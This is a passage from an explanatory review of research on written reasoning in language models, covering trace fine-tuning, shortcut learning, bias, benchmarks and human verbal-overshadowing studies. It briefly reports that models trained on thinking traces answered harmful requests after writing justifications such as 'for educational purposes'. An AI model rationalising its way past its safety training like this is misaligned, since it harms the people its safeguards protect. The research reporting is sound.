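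Ren and colleagues also compared different training data for the same base model, Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with thinking | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, thinking removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
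| Number game, with thinking | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

This is the best evidence among these studies about the effect of the written reasoning itself, because two rows use the same problems and final solutions. Including the thinking in training raised scores by 15 points on science questions, which the training data didn't cover. Even training on long traces from a simple arithmetic game helped more on science than training on varied mathematics without thinking. Habits such as checking and backtracking may therefore transfer between subjects. However, the solutions without thinking kept their step-by-step summaries, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

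Weaker models given the same traces improved little or got worse, and tended to copy the traces' length but not their useful reasoning patterns. Training with thinking also made models less safe. They answered harmful requests after writing justifications, such as that the answer was for educational purposes. The drop in safety was much smaller without the thinking.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* that supervised traces can transfer from artificial problems to realistic ones. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on three tasks: satisfying logical formulas, continuing number sequences, and working backwards from goals to the facts that would make them true. The models then gained up to 14.6 points on questions about material such as detective stories and claims from Twitter. Traces from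 the logical-formula task transferred best.

Many of these traces must have been wrong, because Cao and colleagues removed only very short responses, and one of their two teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B, solved just 33%, 55% and 16% of the problems in the three tasks. Yet the smaller Llama model did better on the realistic questions after training on formula traces from this teacher (58.7%) than on those from a much more accurate Qwen model (54.8%). *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar cases, including one in which just ten examples with corrupted content improved a model substantially. Models often seem to learn how to lay out a solution more than what it contains. But Cao and colleagues didn't train a model on bare answers or use reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether either would have done as well.

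Correct traces can also differ in how well they transfer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) trained models on solutions to the same problems from two comparable teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reproduced them more accurately in training but generalized worse. Removing DeepSeek-R1 traces that often branched into new approaches raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 3.6 points.

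So the choice between reward and fixed traces matters less than it first seemed, and the results so far depend heavily on the quantity, variety and difficulty of the data. Reinforcement learning also has limits. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems by Sun and colleagues, includes harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine skills in new ways, and problems that need an unfamiliar strategy. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen models clearly on the harder versions, much less on the new combinations, and hardly at all on the problems that needed a new strategy. These models were small by today's standards, but the pattern is close to what one would expect from the experiments with fixed traces.

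### Irrelevant context shortens reasoning

The text around a problem can also make it unfamiliar. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models grade-school word problems with an added sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. Models in 2026 do much better, but irrelevant text still affects how they reason.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare in front of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from 8,003 to 3,762 tokens, or by 53%. With thinking turned off, its responses became only 19% shorter. The same happened to other models on olympiad problems:

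| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

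Reasoning also became shorter when the prompt contained two problems, and usually when the problem followed an unrelated exchange. Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. After an earlier exchange, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on science questions, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. In more detailed tests on two models, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

The models mostly did less checking when the prompt included Shakespeare, and they didn't seem confused by it. The traces that the researchers read mentioned it briefly, if at all. In Qwen3-32B's traces, the part before the first proposed answer became 12% shorter and the part after it 36% shorter. The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from finished traces and had the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, but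 in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model was also more confident about the same partial solution when the irrelevant text was present.

Less checking explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning traces that followed irrelevant text from Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the irrelevant text still there, and to 69.3% when the text was removed before the check, which is still well below 74.5%. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant context. This largely restored the length of its reasoning but barely improved its accuracy, which rose from 89.1% to 89.8% with 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation.

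This affects how to interpret the controlled experiments, which set the amount of reasoning by design. A reasoning model controls how much it writes, and that control can itself fail under distribution shift.

### Do changes of approach help?

Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" in the middle of a solution and try something else. Reports of this in DeepSeek's models encouraged the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to notice and correct their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million traces, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at different stages of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a real change of approach. Such changes occurred in about 6% of traces and became no more useful as training went on.

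For the small Qwen model, traces with a change of approach were correct 2.6% of the time and other traces 16.4% of the time. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the changes were in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. The results for each task are more informative:

| Task | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
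|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, models were much less accurate on attempts in which they changed approach, and this also held for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. This is partly because models change approach more often on hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap shrinks from 18 points to 8. In crosswords, the same comparison shrinks the apparent advantage of changing approach from 11 points to 3, and it is no longer statistically significant.

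Even the 8-point difference doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model probably changes course when an attempt is already going badly and would often have failed anyway. The researchers also ran the model a second time with an instruction to reconsider. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about twice as many answers changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour. Reconsidering can therefore help, at least in mathematics, but a spontaneous change of approach is weak evidence that the model has found a better one.

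### From puzzles to open problems

In 2025, many people took *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that reasoning models have a hard limit. The study tested models with and without thinking on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models without thinking did as well or better on small puzzles. The models with thinking did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on large ones.

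Critics replied that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 15 discs this is 32,767, so a model can run out of space while listing the moves, even if it can describe the method and write a short program to produce the list. The study is still a useful example of how errors accumulate in long outputs, but it is a poor guide to which problems reasoning models can solve.

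Leading models now solve far more difficult problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

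Memorised answers probably don't explain this progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the withheld ones. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant.

New theorems are even stronger evidence. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped prove a bound of 186. No training data could have contained that proof, so models can reach correct results that are new to everyone. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that they only repeat what they have seen.

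It is hard to tell whether a new proof only combines known techniques in a new way, which is where the theory predicts that written steps help most, or contains a step unlike anything in the training data. Checking would require searching the training data for each step, and for the leading models, only the companies that developed them could do that.

These results also don't isolate the effect of written reasoning. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort and gives no score for direct answering. In the GPT-5 Pro tests, Epoch AI let models search the web and run code, so a program could carry out some of the steps. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and training methods, any of which could account for part of the improvement.

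The software around a model can change its score considerably. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which changes two settings. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World*. This 37-point difference is larger than most effects of written reasoning measured in controlled experiments.

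Comparing Astra with and without thinking would remove most of these problems, but the result might not apply to earlier models. OpenAI says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. If more of the reasoning now happens inside the network, direct answering will do better than before, and the measured benefit of writing out the steps will shrink even if the model reasons just as much.

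## Whether reasoning replaces shortcuts or works through them

Written steps could steer a model away from shortcuts, but it could also take a shortcut within them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate a shortcut in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* with a small transformer trained to say whether two numbers, a and b, add up to at least 10. The shortcut is to ignore b and say yes whenever a is at least 5. This works for 7 and 8 and for 2 and 3, but fails for 6 and 1, which add up to 7, and for 4 and 9, which add up to 13.

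The training labels followed the shortcut in 70% of the examples and the true rule in the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was correct on 77.6% of the test pairs where the shortcut is right, but on only 3.2% of those where the shortcut is wrong. Guessing would score about 50% on both.

Suppose a cue gives the right answer 90% of the time, both in training and on an ordinary test. A model that only follows the cue scores 90%, and so does a model that solves the problems properly but gets one in ten wrong. Their scores would still match if the test had more problems of the same kind. On a test where the cue is right only 10% of the time, the first model scores 10% and the second still scores 90%.

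Cao and Liu's team did not compare models with and without written steps, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have prevented the failure. Other studies' results on this question conflict.

### How written steps could weaken a shortcut

A model asked for the birth date of a person's spouse can take a shortcut by associating the person with the date without first identifying the spouse. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, describes a study that found this shortcut in models answering directly. The models represented the spouse internally when they combined the facts, but not when they used the shortcut. Excluding questions that allowed the shortcut reduced performance by almost a factor of three. In another study, models doing arithmetic without written steps had learned to ignore the order of the operations.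 This worked on problems with a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the premises came in random order.

A model that writes down the spouse's name has what it needs to reason properly to the answer, but it could still ignore the name. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time to test whether models use their written steps. They replaced the steps with random ones, or added a false suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, replacing the steps affects the answer and adding the suggestion doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 met this standard on five of six tasks and GPT-4 on two. On addition problems, the false suggestion lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 99.6% to 97.8%.

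The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that training to reason made the difference. But Fu and colleagues also tracked models during reinforcement learning and found that they relied less on spurious features and more on their reasoning steps as training went on. Models trained only to imitate reasoning traces did not improve in this way.

But the false suggestion is only one kind of shortcut, and GPT-4 largely ignored it on the other five tasks. An answer can also depend on written steps that contain a shortcut.

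### Implicit social bias

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, report some of the largest reductions. They used a word-association task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with other concepts. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and writes a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The bias score is

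share of career words given "Ben" + share of family words given "Julia" − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. A model that assigns "Ben" to 3 of 7 career words and "Julia" to 5 of 7 family words scores 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. Apsel and Jones tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each stereotype and condition.

| Model | How they added reasoning | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
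|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Switched to a reasoning model (o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Turned thinking on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Turned thinking on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Added "let's think step by step" | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The paper reports a reduction of up to 91%, which matches the fall in the OpenAI models' score for associating Black people with guilt, from 0.998 to 0.094. Claude's score for gender and careers fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.028. But reasoning had almost no effect on associations with light and dark skin, perhaps because "light" and "dark" have many meanings unrelated to people. A few scores got worse. The OpenAI models' bias against old people rose from 0.467 to 0.752, and Claude's slight bias in favor of "fat" over "thin" grew from −0.131 to −0.719.

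The Claude comparison provides the best evidence of an effect because it used the same model in both conditions, whereas the OpenAI comparison used two models that also differ in their training. The Llama result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompt that asked the model to think step by step also told it not to include any additional text. Gemini is the real exception, since its average bias hardly changed even with its thinking mode on.

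Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to reduce such biases because of a theory about how they arise. People pick up regularities in their surroundings without trying to, which psychologists call implicit statistical learning. They come to associate things that often occur together, whatever they consciously believe. Language models learn from similar regularities in text. In experiments with artificial grammars, people who must explain their reasoning get worse at using what they have learned this way, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found the same for models. Reasoning might therefore weaken all associations of this kind, including stereotypes.

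A second experiment tested this with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral in itself but often occurs near words such as "damage", while "restore" often occurs near words such as "peace". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model, and the tendency rose slightly, though not significantly, in the OpenAI models and Claude.

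So reasoning does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it helps some models apply values from their safety training, which discourages stereotypes but not associations with the word "cause". They did not examine the models' reasoning to test this explanation. The task also has no correct answers, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model has replaced a shortcut with a better method. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more explicit tests.

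### Training on data that reward a shortcut

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A typical test question is "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks the beans are?" Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found shortcuts in four of eight popular theory-of-mind datasets. In one, Hi-ToM, a model can correctly answer 95% of the questions by naming where the object was when the first person named in the question (here Nathan) left the scene. This shortcut works for 99% of the questions with the most layers of belief.

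The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes in three ways: supervised training on answers alone, reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with it. They trained one set on ExploreToM, which contains shortcuts, and another on OpenToM, in which their checks found none.

| Model | Training | Trained and tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained and tested on OpenToM |
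|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| 3B | Answers only | 96.4% | 32.5% | 77.4% |
| 3B | Reinforcement, no reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| 3B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 83.0% |
| 7B | None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| 7B | Answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| 7B | Reinforcement, no reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| 7B | Reinforcement, with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

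The 7B models ranked in exactly the opposite order on ExploreToM, which contains shortcuts, and OpenToM, which does not. Training with reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on OpenToM. The differences on ExploreToM are under 2 points, however, so the safer conclusion is that the shortcuts hid the advantage of reasoning. This could explain why an earlier study that used ExploreToM and Hi-ToM found that supervised training beat reinforcement learning.

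The models learned the shortcuts even though they wrote out their reasoning. All six models trained on ExploreToM did worse on Hi-ToM than before training. Hi-ToM has a strong shortcut of its own, so its scores don't cleanly measure how well the models understand other people's beliefs. Their written reasoning also got worse, and about 90% of the traces from models trained on such data were logically unsound.

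After training on clean data, reasoning did transfer. The 7B model trained on OpenToM with reasoning scored 70.4% on ToMATO, another clean dataset, compared with 67.5% before training and 56.8% after supervised training. Zhong and colleagues also reversed the correct answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". This lowered the accuracy of the model trained with reasoning from 89.1% to 81.2%, and that of the supervised model from 83.1% to 66.0%. But these two models differ in their training method as well as in whether they write steps. Only the OpenToM results separate the effect of writing steps from that of the training method. On that dataset, adding reasoning to reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy by 10.4 points.

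### Why more data may not help

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, use a causal model to explain why rewarding correct answers can teach shortcuts. Let C be the feature that really determines the answer, S the shortcut and R the reward. They assume that in the training data, R is independent of C once S is known:

P(R | S, C) = P(R | S)

In the addition example, this would hold if every training pair with a ≥ 5 added up to at least 10 and no other pair did. Knowing whether a ≥ 5 would then be enough to tell which answer earns the reward, without calculating the sum.

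A model can therefore earn the full reward with an internal representation Z that depends only on S. Such a Z contains no information about C beyond what S provides, or I(Z; C | S) = 0. Chen and colleagues also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the real method. The first assumption guarantees that a shortcut solution exists, and the second is why they expect training to find it.

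For a model that relies only on the shortcut, they derive a lower bound on the error outside the training distribution:

error ≥ (1 − η) · δ

Here η is the share of the problem space where the shortcut still works, and δ is the smallest average loss on the rest. If the shortcut works for 70% of problems and always fails on the others, the error rate is at least 30%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so adding more that fit the shortcut would not help. Adding examples that contradict the shortcut would help, because the reward would then depend on C as well, but the bound doesn't give the number a model needs.

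The argument applies whether or not the model writes out its steps, as long as the reward depends only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues propose instead rewarding each step that passes a check. Their proof that this excludes shortcuts assumes that a model using a shortcut can't write steps that pass, which is most of what they need to prove.

They tested both kinds of reward on 472 competition problems and on versions of the same problems with changed rules. For example, the prompt might include the rule that addition comes before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14.

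| Model | Reward | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The models rewarded for final answers often wrote down the new rule correctly but then calculated in the standard order, a clear case of an old habit persisting in written reasoning. The standard order of operations is an unusual shortcut, though, because it is correct in practically all ordinary mathematics. The paper also describes the training only briefly, so the models rewarded for each step may have had more practice following stated rules.

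### Likely answers and written steps

A 2024 study of shift ciphers shows how a model can reason and use a shortcut in the same response. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had found that models answering without written steps could decode almost nothing except shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts in online text (13 is popular for hiding spoilers). This suggests that the models had memorised these shifts and had no general method.

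Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. GPT-4's average accuracy across all 25 shifts rose to 32%, from zero on most of them without steps. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers, so it was able to do the underlying arithmetic. They identified three influences on its accuracy with written steps:

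- Noisy step-by-step work. Accuracy fell as the shift increased to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25. A shift of 25 is easy because one can undo it by moving each letter forward one place, so the difficulty of a shift n depends on the smaller of n and 26 − n.
- Memorization. Accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, although this is the hardest shift by the same measure.
- The probability of the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner", but only 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw".

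The table shows where the effect of probability arises. It gives their counts for the steps and the final answers on 100 strings of each type.

| Shift | Type of answer | All written steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common words | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense strings | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Common words | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Nonsense strings | 16 | 26 |

The written steps were about as accurate for nonsense as for common words. Nearly all the difference came from the last stage, when GPT-4 put the letters together. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, the model may write STAY, which corrects a mistake if the right answer is STAY but introduces one if it is STAZ. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer after correct steps for 14 of the 100 nonsense strings. With a shift of 13, many correct answers after faulty steps probably came from memory.

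*CipherBank* (2025) tested newer models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on a range of ciphers and sorted their mistakes by type. On two of the harder ciphers, all the models often failed to decode names correctly. One would expect this if they still favoured likely words, since names are harder to guess from context. But sorting mistakes by type can't show how much probability, memorization and noise each contribute. Measuring this would require varying the probability of the answer, as Prabhakar and colleagues did.

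### Data, reward and task

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training data determine whether a reasoning model learns a shortcut. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning about a picture and then rate the picture's quality. The reward depended on how close the rating was to the average human rating. They added a cue to each prompt, such as a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source. The cue matched the human rating for about 90% of the training pictures in one version of the model, while in the other they shuffled the same cues at random.

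The table shows the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, first when the cue agrees with the human rating and then when the cue is reversed.

| Cue | Before training | Trained with predictive cues | Trained with shuffled cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad source | 0.727 → 0.407 | 0.881 → −0.027 | 0.823 → 0.819 |
| Suggested rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.823 → −0.315 | 0.878 → −0.011 | 0.814 → 0.817 |
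| Long or short irrelevant text | 0.591 → 0.637 | 0.891 → 0.594 | 0.822 → 0.825 |
| Letter A or B | 0.611 → 0.618 | 0.843 → 0.799 | 0.818 → 0.819 |

On an ordinary benchmark with the same cues, the models that had learned the shortcut would look better than the others. When Li and colleagues reversed the statement about the source, the correlation disappeared. Even irrelevant text became a shortcut when its length predicted the rating. But training with shuffled cues nearly eliminated the original model's tendency to follow the statements and suggested ratings. The same reward, with the same kind of written reasoning, can therefore create a shortcut or remove one. The study didn't test a version that answers without written reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning made the shortcuts stronger or weaker.

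The type of reward also matters. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code while it reasoned. During training, factual questions carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index. Adding this tag to grade-school math problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy only fell from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only final answers would not have revealed the problem. The researchers then had another model judge each tool use and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. After training with this penalty, the tag no longer led to extra searches.

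The shortcut formed only for web search, which the model had learned to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training. Its accuracy on harder mathematics problems stayed flat, and tags suggesting Python code had little effect on those problems. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-related tags on the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

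Finally, the effect depends on whether the task requires written steps. Li and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning about one picture with its reasoning about another. Before training, the ratings mostly followed the substituted reasoning. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models' ratings mostly followed the picture in front of them. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning made answers depend more on the steps. The two results may be compatible because a model can judge a picture by looking at it, whereas long calculations are hard to do without writing anything down. Similarly, when GPT-4 was given random steps, its accuracy barely changed on addition (99.8% to 99.4%) but fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication.

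A model that can answer without its reasoning steps can use a shortcut to get the answer directly from the prompt, regardless of the steps it writes. If the model needs the steps, a shortcut can affect the answer only through them, as happened when models applied the usual order of operations to the problems with changed rules. Rewarding each step can then correct the shortcut, but rewarding the final answer can do so only if the training data include problems where the shortcut fails.

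## When putting thoughts into words makes people perform worse

Long before language models existed, psychologists were studying how putting thoughts into words can make people perform worse. In a typical experiment, two groups do the same task, but one also has to describe something, explain it or report its thoughts. On some tasks, this group does worse. The usual explanation is that people do these tasks best with a mental process that is hard to express in words, and verbalising draws them away from it. This mismatch between the task and the way of thinking differs from distribution shift because it can do harm even when the test is exactly like the practice.

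### Describing a face

The best-known experiments are by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*. Participants watched a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face while the others did an unrelated task, and later everyone tried to pick him out from eight photographs. When the description came 20 minutes after the film, just before the test, 39% of those who described the face chose the right man, compared with 64% of the others. This effect, in which describing something impairs later recognition of it, is now usually called verbal overshadowing.

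Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect was a correlation of about 0.12. If half of all participants recognise the face, this means recognition rates differ by about 12 percentage points.

Many laboratories then repeated two of the original experiments with a shared protocol. Their *Registered Replication Report* (2014) confirmed the effect but showed that timing mattered. Describing the robber 20 minutes after the film lowered the identification rate by 16 percentage points, but describing him straight away lowered it by only 4. In 10 of the 31 laboratories that ran the immediate version, people who described the robber identified him more often than those who didn't. In his commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler called the results "unequivocal support"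 for verbal overshadowing.

However, the robber was in every line-up in these experiments, so they could not distinguish worse memory from greater caution. A person who has struggled to describe a face may become more cautious and choose nobody, which lowers the identification rate even if their memory is intact. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore added line-ups without the robber in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. They also tested people with a single photograph, as the police sometimes do. The table shows how many people correctly identified the robber without and with a description.

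| Experiment | Description straight after the film | Description 20 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Schooler and Engstler-Schooler | 71% → 49% | 64% → 39% |
| *Registered Replication Report* | 55% → 51% | 54% → 38% |
| Wilson and colleagues, line-up | 49% → 52% | 62% → 38% |
| Wilson and colleagues, single photograph | 65% → 57% | 68% → 43% |

People who gave a description did become more cautious. With single photographs and a delayed description, they wrongly accused an innocent man 17% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. But caution was only part of the explanation. Wilson and colleagues also measured how well people could tell the robber from innocent men, regardless of how cautious they were, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A delayed description lowered this score from 0.77 to 0.70, while an immediate one made no significant difference. The pattern was the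 same with line-ups.

So the delayed effect is a real loss of memory performance, but it hardly changes how far one can trust an identification. If half of all line-ups contain the robber, the rates in the delayed line-up experiment (62% correct and 9% false identifications without a description, 38% and 7% with one) imply that an identified suspect is guilty about 87% of the time without a description and 84% with one.

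Wilson and colleagues think the delay matters because people forget the details that distinguish one face from another, then rely on the vaguer description they have just given. Delayed descriptions did contain fewer distinguishing words. When people who hadn't seen the film tried to pick out the robber from these descriptions, 14% succeeded with immediate descriptions and 3% with delayed ones. But guessing among eight photographs gives 12.5%, so even the immediate descriptions were of little use, and the two percentages come from only about 11 correct choices among 128 people. Delaying the description also changed two things at once, moving it further from the film and closer to the test.

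### Rules that people can use but not state

Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters such as TSSXXVV. The strings came from an artificial grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets where each route from the entrance to the exit spells out a valid string. People could then sort new strings into valid and invalid ones with about 65% accuracy, although they could not explain the rules well. Reber also found that people told to look for rules took longer to memorise the strings and often sorted new ones less accurately, but some later studies did not find that looking for rules made people perform worse.

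Looking for rules might hurt performance only because it distracts people from memorising. To rule this out, Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, asked for the rules only after the memorising was over. Students learned 15 letter strings that followed an artificial grammar. Ten students then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had picked up, while 11 others wrote down the rules of a sport. Everyone then sorted 88 cards by whether the string on each was valid. Half the strings had one wrong letter. The students who had described the grammar sorted 47.7 cards correctly on average, and the others 56.1. Guessing would give 44, so writing down the rules removed about two-thirds of what the students appeared to have learned.

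A study of 21 people is weak evidence for such a large effect. The paper reports p < 0.01, but its test statistic (t = 2.509 with 19 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.02 on the usual two-sided test. The result became influential anyway, and researchers later adapted the task for language models.

It is also unclear what the students had learned. Reber believed that people unconsciously learn the structure of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, ran three experiments to show that conscious knowledge of letter pairs could be enough. For example, Fallshore and Schooler's invalid strings included TPXS, but P never follows T in their valid strings. Anyone who has noticed this can reject TPXS without knowing the grammar, and can easily explain why. If people mostly rely on such letter pairs, it is harder to argue that verbalising interferes with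 knowledge that words can't express. The students might instead have written down wrong rules and then followed them.

### Explaining categories that have exceptions

Explaining usually helps people learn because it makes them look for a pattern that covers many cases. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two category-learning experiments, one with artefacts and one with social categories, and prompted some participants to explain why items belonged to their categories. According to *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, the people who explained learned more slowly and made more errors when the pattern had exceptions.

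Suppose a learner has to sort ten vehicles, and a simple rule based on their features is right for eight of them. A learner who keeps trying to explain the categories may stay with the rule and get 80%, while one who memorises each vehicle's category has more to remember but can reach 100%. Explaining does harm here because it leads people to look for a broad, simple rule, not because the vehicles are hard to describe, as faces are.

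### Insight problems

In an insight problem, the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly. For example, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" People who assume that the doctor is a man get stuck until they realize the doctor is the boy's mother.

In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks gave students six insight problems and interrupted them after two minutes on each. One group wrote down how it had been trying to solve the problem, and the other did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%. The crossword group's advantage did not come from having a break. In a second experiment with 123 students, the rates were 37.3% after writing, 47.5% after the crossword and 51.2% with no interruption.

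Much of the difference appeared before anyone had written anything. In the first experiment, the writing group had solved 15.3% of the problems by the time of the interruption and the crossword group 21.7%, a gap that was not statistically significant on its own. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the students, who knew they would have to report their strategies, may have silently put their thoughts into words from the start. The gap could also be due to chance, though it appeared again in the second experiment.

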